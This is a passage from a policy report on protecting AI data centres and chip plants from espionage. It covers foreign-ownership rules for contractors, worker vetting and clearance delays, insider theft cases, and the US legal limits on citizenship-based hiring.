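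Congress loosened these rules in December 2024. It raised the threshold from $10 million, cut the 80 per cent citizenship quotas to 65 per cent and dropped a requirement that a large bidder's recent turnover match the value of the project. The State Department's *The U.S. Department of State Implements Legislative Changes* (2025) says the aim was to open bidding to more companies, including "smaller, specialized, or newer firms". Congress also raised the minimum number of bidders from two to three, which makes the restriction easier to lift because two American bids are no longer enough to keep foreign companies out.

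### Foreign ownership and classified contracts

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't hold a classified contract until it has dealt with the problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes most of these decisions. GAO estimates that DCSA oversees the handling of secrets on 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts.

The company starts by filling in the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. Among other things, it must disclose any foreign person who owns 5 per cent or more of any class of its shares, according to Mondaq's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, Or Influence Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Officials then check whether any foreign interest has the power to affect the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm the contract. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*,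 the federal regulation on the subject, this power can come through shares, contracts or influence over board appointments, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

Officials weigh several factors rather than applying a single ownership threshold. They look at the company's record on spying against American targets, illegal technology transfers and compliance with US law. They also consider how sensitive the information is, who owns the company up to its ultimate parent, whether a foreign government has a stake, and what security agreements the United States has with the country concerned.

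If they find a problem, a new applicant can't get clearance until a remedy is in place. A company that already has clearance may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. The remedy for foreign ownership depends on how much power the owner has. The shareholdings below are examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| The foreign owner's position | Remedy | What the owner keeps | Access to secrets |
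|---|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to choose a director, such as 10 per cent | Board resolution shutting the owner out of classified matters | Its shares | No special limit |
| A right to a board seat but no control, such as 25 per cent | Security control agreement, with at least one cleared American outside director | Its seat and a voice in the business | No special limit |
| Effective control | Special security agreement, with cleared outside directors and a security committee | A minority of board seats | May need extra approval for the most sensitive categories |
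| Effective control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Its investment and a say in a few major decisions | No special limit |

A company can also be under foreign influence without a foreign shareholder. In that case it may have to end a loan or contract, earn less of its income abroad, or physically separate the unit that does the classified work.

For a foreign-controlled builder, the most important choice is between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement. Under a special security agreement, the owner still has a direct say in running the business. But if the job involves top-secret information or the most closely held intelligence, officials must first decide that giving the company access is in the national interest. For that intelligence, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must also agree, and it has 30 days to answer but can take longer if it asks for more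 information. A foreign-controlled company hoping to build a data hall for an intelligence agency could therefore lose the job because approval takes too long.

A proxy agreement avoids this step by removing the owner from running the company. Three cleared US citizens with no previous connection to the company or its owner vote the foreign shares and sit on the board. They need the owner's approval only to sell all or a large part of the business, pledge its shares, merge or dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust is almost identical, but the trustees also take legal title to the shares. The company must be able to survive on its own, which could be hard for a contractor that relies on its parent's engineers and specialist equipment.

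All these remedies depend on the government knowing about the foreign interest. In 2005, GAO's *Industrial Security* reported that the agency then in charge, which oversaw more than 11,000 cleared sites, relied on contractors to report their own foreign ties. GAO recommended collecting and analysing data to find out whether the oversight worked, but the Pentagon declined. The agency later began sending its field offices weekly news of business deals that might affect cleared companies. This is a sensible check on self-reporting, though it would do little to reveal an investor hidden behind a private company.

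### Extending the test to unclassified work

In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed to apply the ownership test to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. In a passage quoted by Venable (2026), it argued that foreign adversaries had exploited the lack of ownership checks on such contracts to reach sensitive information and technology. The Pentagon estimates that the change would affect 37,740 organisations, about 21,511 of them small businesses (National Law Review, *Defense Contractors Face Expansion of National Security Disclosure and Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) calls this a nearly 20-fold expansion.

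Bidders would file the same form as companies with security clearances. Officials could not award, extend or modify a contract unless the contractor had an "eligible" status in DCSA's system. If DCSA found a risk that the company could manage, the company would have 90 days to put a remedy in place. The Pentagon has not specified which remedies it would expect of companies without clearances. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, supports risk-based checks but warned in its comments that the rule could delay purchases and create barriers for subcontractors. The Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) counted only 36 comments, including the council's, which is few for a rule that would affect tens of thousands of companies.

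Comments on the proposed rule closed on 6 July, and it was not yet final when Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors* (2026) summarised it. The rule would generally exempt commercial products and services unless a senior official decided that a purchase posed a particular security risk. An AI company that sold the Pentagon the same cloud service as it sold everyone else might therefore avoid the check. The Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would cover many more contracts by lowering the threshold to $500,000, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

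### Rules that favour home-made goods

Domestic-preference rules are meant to support home industry, though they can look like security rules. Under the Buy American Act of 1933, federal agencies favour American materials for public buildings in the United States. They can still use foreign materials if the American ones cost too much, and trade agreements waive the preference for many countries' goods on larger contracts. The Build America, Buy America Act of 2021 covers infrastructure that states, cities and others build with federal money. The iron, steel, manufactured products and construction materials must be American unless the funding agency grants a waiver, for example because American goods would raise the project's total cost by more than 25 per cent. A privately financed AI campus normally falls outside both laws.

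These preferences depend on where a product comes from, regardless of the risk it poses. A transformer from a friendly country could fail the test, while one made in an American factory with a hostile owner could pass. Domestic production may make a supplier easier to inspect, but neither law requires anyone to investigate the factory's staff or open the transformer.

For embassy projects worth more than $5 million that don't involve technical security, the Percy Amendment also gives American firms a price preference. Officials take 10 per cent off an American firm's price when they compare bids. An American bid of $20 million would count as $18 million and beat a foreign bid of $19 million, so the government would pay $1 million extra. Under U.S. Code (2023), a bidder can qualify if US citizens or permanent residents own more than half of it, or through a record of incorporation in the United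 States. Oddly, the 1986 security law does not take shareholders into account.

Officials may give weight to an earlier approval. In a bid protest summarised by Wifcon, a contracting officer had accepted a joint venture's experience partly because its American partner had previously qualified for a much larger project. The challenge to that judgment failed.

### Britain, India and the WTO

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, allows public bodies to exclude a supplier as a threat to national security, though most need a minister's agreement first. Ministers can also put a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation, and can limit a national security ban to certain kinds of contract. For instance, they could ban a company from selling security cameras to the government but still let it sell office chairs. Public bodies must also ask bidders about their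 intended subcontractors and check whether any are on the list.

India took a blunter approach in July 2020, weeks after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers. The finance ministry barred bidders from countries that share a land border with India unless they registered with a government committee. Registration required political clearance from the foreign ministry and security clearance from the home ministry. The order did not name China, but it exempted countries that received Indian credit or development aid, which left China as the obvious target. Officials had to check who ultimately owned a bidder, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by bidding through a subsidiary in Singapore. Winners of works contracts also could not subcontract to unregistered companies from restricted countries.

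India's approach is easier to administer, because officials don't have to build a case against each company, but it also affects harmless ones. Britain's is fairer to suppliers but slower to respond to a new threat, because a company that a foreign intelligence service has just set up will not be on any list.

Members of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, promise to open many of their public contracts to one another's companies. Article III lets a member take any action "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms or anything else indispensable for national security or defence. This exception easily covers an embassy's secure rooms, but its use for an ordinary government office block would be harder to justify. Neither China nor India has joined the agreement,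 so members don't need the exception to turn away a bidder whose only trading rights come from China. The exception matters more when a government wants to exclude companies from a friendly country.

### What fewer bidders cost

Embassy contracts are the best place to test the trade-off between security and competition because American auditors have counted the bidders. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2009) reported that the State Department received at least two bids, the legal minimum at the time, for 60 of the 61 projects it awarded from 1999 to 2008. But the number of bids fell over the later years. The last row below shows averages calculated from the inspector general's review of eight later contracts.

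| Contracts awarded | Firms that qualified, per project | Bids per project |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Fiscal 2006 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Fiscal 2008 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Eight contracts, December 2016 to September 2021 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

The nationality rule did not change between 2002 and 2008, so it cannot by itself explain the drop. GAO found that larger projects attracted fewer qualified firms because bidders had to show they had the finances for them. The average estimated cost of a project fell from $69 million in 2005 to $50 million in 2006, and the number of qualified firms per project almost doubled. The average cost then rose to about $110 million by 2008, and the number of firms fell sharply.

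Contractors had other reasons not to bid. They told GAO that they had lost money on 22 of 53 completed projects. Five firms that had built 27 embassies, consulates and annexes, worth $1.63 billion in total, stopped bidding between 2006 and 2008, blaming poor profits and the department's management. Contractors also complained of tight schedules, remote sites and the difficulty of finding and keeping American workers with clearances. The staffing difficulty is a direct result of security requirements, but it comes from the rules for workers rather than the rules on who may bid.

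In 2007 the State Department told Congress that the pool of qualified American contractors was almost at capacity and that weaker competition would raise costs. It asked for the power to waive the citizenship and financial requirements. GAO objected that the department had not determined whether enough qualified firms existed or what risks the waivers would bring. Congress did not act on the proposal.

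Competition was still weak more than a decade later. The inspector general found that a single contractor won 14 of the 20 embassy and consulate contracts, worth $5.55 billion in all, that the department awarded in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. In the eight contracts examined closely, 36 firms qualified but only 23 bid. Preparing a bid can cost as much as $500,000, according to one official. For two of the projects the department offered losing bidders $100,000 to $125,000 towards their costs, and all seven qualified firms bid. For the other six, 16 of the 29 qualified firms bid. Two projects are too few to prove that the payments drew more bids, but the payments are small next to the contracts. Paying five losing bidders the top rate would have cost $625,000, on contracts worth $548 million.

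Four of the eight projects, in Nassau, New Delhi, Tegucigalpa and Mexico City, attracted only two bids. If that happened today, the three-bidder test would lift the restriction on $1.6 billion of the $2.6 billion in contracts. Foreign companies would still have to pass the ownership test to do classified work, so the practical effect might be small.

None of this shows how much the bidding rule itself adds to construction costs. The State Department reported that embassy construction costs rose from about $5,000 per square metre in 2001 to more than $13,000 in 2008, but attributed much of the increase to more expensive materials and a weaker dollar. GAO's *Embassy Management* (2024) put the cost of the 99 embassies built since the 1998 bombings in East Africa at about $40 billion, and emphasised inflation and later additions to finished buildings. The evidence doesn't isolate the rule's effect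 on delay either. For the eight contracts, the time between the first public notice and the award ranged from about six months for Mexico City to almost two years for Lagos, but that includes the ordinary work of choosing a contractor.

The audits suggest that the government could win back some bidders without giving up its security checks by paying part of the cost of unsuccessful bids, giving more notice and writing clearer contracts. The inspector general recommended announcing projects nine to twelve months before the formal process begins, as the US Army Corps of Engineers typically does. For the eight contracts, firms had 24 to 54 days from the first notice to submit their qualifications.

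### Subcontractors and private developers

The American-company test for embassy contracts applies only to the main contractor, which may subcontract up to half the contract's value. In 1986, however, Congress told the State Department to tighten its security procedures for subcontractors and to control who could see the blueprints. On classified contracts, the ownership test likewise does not cover a subcontractor with no access to classified information, such as a ductwork supplier.

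The Pentagon's proposed rule would go further down the supply chain by requiring main contractors to confirm that every subcontractor with more than $5 million of work is eligible. But the value of a subcontract is a poor guide to the risk, because the firm that fits the door locks or cameras may have a small contract and access to every room. Britain's subcontractor check has no $5 million threshold, but it only finds firms already on the debarment list.

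A private developer can choose its contractors much more freely than a government agency can. American agencies must normally hold "full and open competition" under a 1984 law, announce their criteria in advance and defend their choice if a losing bidder protests. The owner of an AI campus can invite three firms it trusts, or negotiate with one. It can reject a bid because of the bidder's parent company without giving a reason, although laws against racial and other discrimination still apply. It can also demand the name and owners of every subcontractor and reserve the right to veto any of them.

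The same freedom lets a developer choose a foreign-owned builder for good commercial reasons. CTCI Americas, which helped lead work on TSMC's first Arizona plant, belongs to a Taiwanese engineering group. That ownership would trigger the government's test on a classified American project, but a Taiwanese builder's experience is an advantage at a Taiwanese company's chip plant.

A developer can put the questions from the government's public ownership form in its own contracts, at every level and with no $5 million threshold. But it doesn't have DCSA's investigators or access to secret intelligence about a bidder.

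## Checking the people who build and run the site

Governments and owners check individual workers as well as companies, because a company with no ownership concerns can still send a dishonest electrician. These checks range from a passport check to a government investigation that takes most of a year. They are fairly good at detecting false identities, criminal records and lies on application forms, but much worse at detecting a spy with a real name, a clean record and a believable job history, which is the kind of person an intelligence service would choose to place in a building.

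### From a passport to a full clearance

The simplest check confirms that workers are who they claim to be and may legally work in the country. Any employer can do it, often in a day, and employers in the United States must. All later checks depend on it, because a criminal-record search under a borrowed name returns someone else's record. On a building site the employer is usually a subcontractor, so the owner of an AI campus sees the result only if the contract gives the owner that right.

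British employers can ask for a basic criminal-record check on anyone, but it leaves out older convictions that the law treats as spent. Standard and enhanced checks go further, but the law reserves them for certain kinds of work, such as caring for children, so most data-centre jobs don't qualify. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which issues the checks, took an average of 0.7 days for a basic check and 1.1 for a standard one in July 2026, according to its *Police Performance Information* (2026). Enhanced checks took 13.1 days, because the service sends many of them to local police forces, which took 26 days on average to return one. American private employers usually buy a search of court records by name, which can miss convictions in counties the search didn't cover. Neither country's check is likely to find every conviction abroad. A check is still worth doing on a site full of expensive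 chips and copper, where ordinary theft is a real risk.

Employment history is harder to check for builders than for office staff. Former employers can expose an invented job or a dismissal for stealing, but many will confirm only dates, and a pipefitter may have worked for six firms in two years, some of which have since closed. Under the access rule for American nuclear plants, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, if a former employer hasn't answered within three business days, the plant must record that and confirm the job through another source. Britain's baseline check covers identity, right to work, recent employment and criminal record, and usually takes five to ten days, according to Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?*.

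A fingerprint search can reveal an arrest under another identity. A private American employer can get an FBI fingerprint search only where a federal or state law provides for one. Such laws cover nuclear plants but generally not AI data centres. Governments can also search their intelligence files for links to terrorism or a foreign spy service, but they don't give employers access to those files. Britain's lightest check of this kind is the Counter Terrorist Check, which requires an organisation to sponsor the worker. A file search finds only people the agencies have already noticed, so someone recruited as a spy last month will probably pass.

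For a full clearance, investigators also look at debts, foreign contacts, drug use and past conduct, and at the higher levels they interview the applicant and people who know them. They are partly looking for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, such as a gambling debt. Only a government can grant a clearance, and only to someone whose work requires it. The owner of a campus with no government business therefore can't get clearances for its staff, though it can hire people who already hold them.

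### How long a clearance takes

American contractors wait longest for security clearances. An initial Top Secret clearance takes them 243 days on average, and a Secret clearance 197, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to make a decision. Hiring more investigators would not shorten the decision stage, which is the longest.

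Official averages for the whole government look better. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees American vetting, publishes them in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, took 148 days against a target of 75. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret, took 85 days against a target of 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that they also mix contractors with very large numbers of military recruits, so the contractor figures are a better guide for a construction firm.

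Older figures are even less reliable. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method did not follow official guidance, and that the times reported for 2020 to 2024 were too low. The agencies changed the method for data from fiscal 2025.

About 80 per cent of workers start on a preliminary decision instead of waiting eight months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. An agency checks the forms, the fingerprints and a few of the most informative records, then lets the person begin while the full investigation continues. The preliminary decision took about 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. This is a reasonable compromise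 for office workers, because an agency can cut off their access if something turns up later. It suits builders less well, because a builder could hide a device behind a wall in the first month, before the investigation is complete.

Britain aims to finish 85 per cent of Counter Terrorist Checks and Security Checks, the next level up, within 25 days. For Developed Vetting, its most thorough ordinary level, the target is 85 per cent within 95 days. The vetting service began missing those targets in 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. When asked for current average times in November 2025, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis replied only that the service was meeting its agreed targets (*Vetting*, 2025).

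Clearances take too long for a builder to get a whole crew cleared as it arrives. At the Abilene data centre the average worker seems to have stayed less than ten months, barely longer than a Top Secret clearance takes. A builder on a classified project therefore has to find people who already hold clearances, and the supply of cleared electricians is limited.

### Vetting where the work is sensitive but unclassified

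Several governments require or allow checks on people who work at important sites but never see secret information. None of the four schemes below was written for a private AI data centre or chip plant.

| Scheme | Who gets checked | Reach over private AI data centres and chip plants |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant access rule | Anyone with unescorted access, from the time fuel arrives | None |
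| UK baseline and higher checks | Government staff and contractors | Only through a government customer, though anyone can copy the baseline check |
| EU critical-entities directive | People in sensitive roles or with access, at the operator's request | Does not list chip making, and exempts data centres from its vetting provisions |
| Japan's economic-security clearances | People who will see designated government information | Only staff who handle that information |

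The American nuclear rule is the most thorough. A plant must confirm an applicant's identity, review their full credit history, check references who are not relatives and obtain their criminal record. It must contact every employer from the past year and the main employer in each month of the two years before that. Each applicant takes a psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores raise concern or whose job is critical to safety. *Access Authorization*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that plants also test for drugs and alcohol. If one plant refuses someone, another can't let them in, even under escort, until it has run the whole process itself. Applicants can correct their files, and anyone turned down can learn the reasons and ask for an impartial review.

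Yet these checks need not cover most of the people who build a nuclear plant. The full rule takes effect only when fuel is about to enter the protected area, and until then the owner relies on ordinary pre-employment screening and site controls. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed delaying the rule until just before workers load fuel into the reactor. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) argues that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was on the lorry. The commission had already allowed this later start at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021. The proposal would also drop repeat credit checks and let owners escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug-testing programme.

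The commission expects the whole package, most of which concerns guards, barriers and drug testing, to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the plan a way to save reactor owners money at the expense of protection against terrorists. The argument about fuel makes sense for nuclear plants, where the main fear is a release of radiation, but not for data centres, where a worker can install a listening device or a faulty controller years before the first chip arrives.

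Britain's baseline check is far lighter, and a private owner can copy it without government help. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises British organisations on physical and personnel security. Its *Data Centre Security* guidance tells owners to strictly limit access to meet-me rooms, where different companies' networks connect. Elsewhere NPSA notes that an operator may have few of its own staff on site and many people from other organisations, such as customers' engineers, guards, cleaners and maintenance crews. At such a site, an owner that vets only its own employees would miss most of the people in the building. Britain has counted data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, but that status does not by itself oblige an owner to vet anyone.

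The EU's critical-entities directive of 2022 requires member states to set conditions under which an important operator, such as a power or water company, may request background checks. Checks can cover people in sensitive roles, people with physical or remote access, and applicants for those jobs. The authorities must at least confirm the person's identity and look for criminal offences relevant to the post, and other member states have ten working days to answer a query about the person's record there. The directive covers digital infrastructure, but its vetting provisions do not apply to that sector. The EU's cybersecurity rules for data-centre companies call for background checks where the role warrants them and as far as feasible, which gives companies a lot of discretion.

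Japan already had a clearance system for defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism, and in May 2025 a second law extended clearances to economic security. The government can now designate sensitive information that it holds about critical infrastructure and supply chains. Company staff who need to see it must consent to an assessment that covers matters including foreign ties, criminal record, finances, drugs and alcohol. The law would help a Japanese chipmaker receive government warnings about threats to its suppliers. It generally does not cover the chipmaker's own manufacturing recipe or the construction workers who build its plants.

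### How many innocent people a check flags

Spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate check can be useless for finding them. The US National Research Council worked through an example when it reviewed polygraphs for the government. Polygraphs record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, which the report describes as better than a real polygraph could manage. The examiner can adjust how readily the test fails people. A sensitive setting catches 8 of the 10 spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, or 16 per cent of them. That is about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. A less sensitive setting fails only 39 loyal employees, but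 8 of the 10 spies pass.

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but passing everybody would classify 99.9 per cent correctly. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, but accepted that the test might deter some spies and frighten others into confessing, mostly because people believe it works.

The same arithmetic applies to a construction site. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 8,000 builders, roughly the number at Abilene, and that 5 of them work for a foreign intelligence service. Nobody knows the true number at any site, and it may well be zero. Suppose also that the owner screens builders with a method that has the same error rates as the council's imaginary polygraph. American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but the method could be a score based on debts,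 travel and gaps in employment.

| Group screened | Setting | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| The same employees | Strict | 2 | 39 | 20 |
| 8,000 builders, 5 spies (illustrative) | Sensitive | 4 | 1,279 | 320 |
| The same builders | Strict | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 400 people with sensitive access, 5 spies (illustrative) | Sensitive | 4 | 63 | 16 |

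On the sensitive setting, the owner has 1,283 people to investigate. At 20 hours each, that would keep about 13 investigators busy for a year, and many of the workers would leave before their turn came. Dismissing everyone flagged would be quicker, but the project would lose a sixth of its workforce, including 1,279 innocent people.

A second check can make the first one useful if it relies on different evidence. If a follow-up investigation caught 80 per cent of the remaining spies and wrongly accused 1 per cent of the innocent, the owner would end up accusing about 3 spies and 13 innocent people. Doctors work this way when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The council objected that the polygraph had no such follow-up test, and it advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate.

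Screening fewer people also helps. The last row of the table assumes that the owner divides the site so that only 400 people can reach the control systems, network rooms and server halls unsupervised, and that all five spies need one of those jobs to do harm. The same imperfect check then flags 16 innocent people per spy, and one investigator spending 20 hours on each case would finish in less than a year. The second assumption is optimistic, because a spy outside the 400 could also do harm, but the example shows why locks and escorts make vetting more useful.

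All these rows probably overstate how well the checks work. An intelligence service can find out roughly what a background check covers and choose someone who will pass. A criminal-record search therefore probably catches far fewer than 80 per cent of planted workers, though it is quite good at the job it was designed for.

### People who turn after they are hired

A background check at hiring covers only a person's past, so it cannot catch an insider who starts stealing years later. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022, was soon in talks with a Chinese start-up about a senior job there, and later founded an AI company in China. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as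 if Ding was at work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In chip making, the risk from staff often comes when they change employers. Engineers left the Taiwanese operations of the American memory-chip maker Micron for the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and took Micron's technology with them. UMC was developing memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. In October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in an American court and paid a $60 million fine. Fujian Jinhua went to trial, and a judge acquitted it in February 2024. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia.

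All of these people were technical staff, not builders or cleaners, and had good reason to handle the information they took. Skilled insiders may be the greater danger, at least for theft of designs, but they may also be easier to catch, because a file transfer leaves a record on a server, unlike a transmitter under the floor.

It is harder to prove in court that someone was coerced than that they acted for money. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese intelligence exploits family and financial ties to mainland China, including those of American citizens. If that is right, a citizenship requirement would miss some of the people under pressure, while a ban on everyone with relatives in China would exclude many people who are under no pressure. Discrimination law also limits how far a private employer can act on such ties.

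Governments now continuously check people with security clearances. The United States used to reinvestigate them every few years, so someone arrested a month after a review could keep working until the next one. Under continuous vetting, computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff when something changes. DCSA, which runs most American background checks, stopped taking orders for nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. About 984,000 contractor employees are now in its continuous vetting programme.

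Continuous vetting finds problems sooner, but someone still has to investigate each alert. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 the backlog of alert investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. At a meeting with officials, contractors complained that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts and that an open alert could stop an employee from moving to a new project, ClearanceJobs reported. Some of the employees flagged are presumably harmless and others may be real security risks, but all of them can stay in their current jobs until their alerts are investigated.

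Automated searches also find only what reaches a database, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, so they would miss a phone call from a frightened parent abroad. Nuclear plants try to cover that gap by requiring workers with unescorted access to pass an exam on recognising worrying behaviour, take a refresher every year and report their concerns. These workers must also report their own arrests. Plants recheck criminal and credit records every five years, or every three for guards, reactor operators and network administrators. A manager must also reapprove the list of people allowed into the most critical areas at least every 31 days. Reporting worrying behaviour works best among colleagues who know each other well, so it would do more for a data centre's permanent technicians than for a drywall crew that is there for only a few months.

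A private owner could copy much of the nuclear system without any new law, including the monthly review of access lists, and could add logs of who opened which door and copied which file. But it would not receive the government's alerts. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, proposed that the federal government directly help the builders, operators and users of the most advanced AI data centres screen personnel, in return for commitments on security. That would fill a gap that developers can't fill by hiring more investigators, because they have no way to ask whether an intelligence agency already knows of a worker.

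## What employers may not ask or require

A private employer in the United States may look into a worker's past fairly freely but has much less freedom to choose workers by citizenship or birthplace. Personnel rules that are lawful at an embassy or intelligence site are often unlawful on a private AI campus, because only a government requirement makes them lawful. A developer who copies them out of caution could face penalties.

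### Citizens-only jobs

The U.S. Code (2020), in section 1324b of its immigration title, bars employers with more than three staff from refusing to hire, or dismissing, a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. This covers US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents (green-card holders). A permanent resident can lose the protection by not applying for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The section does not stop an employer from rejecting workers because they hold temporary visas, but some courts read an older civil rights law, Section 1981, as protecting non-citizens in general.

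The ban on citizenship discrimination does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the attorney general decides that a citizenship restriction is essential for doing business with a government agency. In a question-and-answer sheet for employers, the Justice Department (2019) called such requirements "rare" and said the vast majority of jobs have none.

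Suppose an electrical contractor is wiring a data hall for an intelligence agency and a private AI campus next door. If the agency's contract requires citizens in the secure rooms, the contractor may reserve those jobs for citizens. It generally can't do so on the campus, even if the wiring and the risk of espionage are the same. Nor can it apply the agency's rule to both crews to simplify paperwork, because the exception covers only discrimination that the government contract requires. A demand from the campus owner or its tenant doesn't qualify, since neither is a government. A federal grant to a chip plant is a harder case, because the exception mentions contracts but not grants.

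An employer may still prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but that does not justify a job advertisement that excludes non-citizens.

The statute sets a penalty of $250 to $2,000 per person affected for a first violation, before adjustment for inflation. A judge can also order the employer to hire the person and pay lost wages. A large site that turned away 500 permanent residents could face up to $1 million in penalties, plus back pay.

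### Export controls are not an excuse

Under US export controls, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum are "US persons", just as citizens are, and their employer needs no licence to show them controlled technical information. Companies have often cited these controls to justify citizens-only hiring, but the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that neither the arms-export rules nor the commercial ones contain any hiring requirements. The rules limit who may see controlled items, so an employer may need a licence before showing one to an employee who is not a US person.

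Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, allegedly reserved 12 mechanic jobs for US citizens because it thought the arms-export rules required it. The company agreed to pay a $37,008 penalty in a May 2021 settlement, according to Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024).

Until at least September 2021, General Motors (GM) made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. For almost two years, it also combined its export check with the check on permission to work, in which workers may choose which documents to show from an official list. The Justice Department announced in April 2023 that GM would pay $365,000, separate the two checks and stop asking permanent residents for foreign passports.

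A chip plant employer may ask workers for proof of US-person status if their jobs involve controlled technology, and should tell them why. The department advises employers to keep those records separate from the work-permission forms and to leave all other workers out of the export check. For example, a pipefitter who never sees a process instruction needs to prove only identity and permission to work.

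### The SpaceX case

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 it discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and refused to hire them because of their status. SpaceX had said in job advertisements and public statements that export law barred it from hiring anyone except citizens and permanent residents. The company was recruiting welders, crane operators, cooks and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. Cooks and dishwashers are unlikely to need rocket designs, so a company-wide rule is hard to defend on security grounds.

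SpaceX denied wrongdoing. In a November 2023 court filing it said export laws impose "strict limitations on whom it can employ", according to General Counsel News' *US Department of Justice Drops Immigration Case Against SpaceX*. SpaceX also argued that the Constitution did not allow the department's administrative judges to hear the case. A federal judge in Texas froze the proceedings on 8 November 2023, before the company had answered the complaint.

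The Justice Department dropped the case on 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. Three days later, the *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the tribunal that hears these complaints, confirmed that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the same claims again. The order does not explain why the department dropped the case. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was then an adviser to the president. On 3 March the Texas court dismissed SpaceX's own lawsuit as moot, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

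No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, so the case is a weak precedent for either side. J.D. Vance, then a senator and later vice-president, had already argued in a 2023 letter to the department that it shouldn't target companies that limit hiring to protect sensitive American technology, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. That is a reasonable argument for changing the statute, but Congress has not changed it.

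### Enforcement in 2026

The department now uses the same section mainly against companies it accuses of favouring foreign workers. The cases concern PERM, a programme in which employers sponsor foreign workers for permanent residence after trying to find qualified Americans.

In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. According to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left PERM jobs off its public careers site, accepted only paper applications for them and advertised them on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten jobs. HR Dive reported that OpenAI denied the allegations.

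Two more companies settled in October. Cloudera, a data-management company, agreed to pay $2 million over seven jobs and lost access to PERM for two years, according to Hindustan Times' *US bars Cloudera from green card sponsorship for two years* (2026). Instacart, the grocery-delivery company, settled for $5 million but said its hiring had been lawful, according to ABC News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026). The Instacart settlement was the fifteenth such agreement since the department relaunched its campaign in 2025.

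The sums have risen from about $3,000 per job at Aerojet Rocketdyne to about $286,000 at Cloudera. An AI company building a data centre is probably at greater risk today from how it sponsors foreign engineers than from advertising jobs to citizens only.

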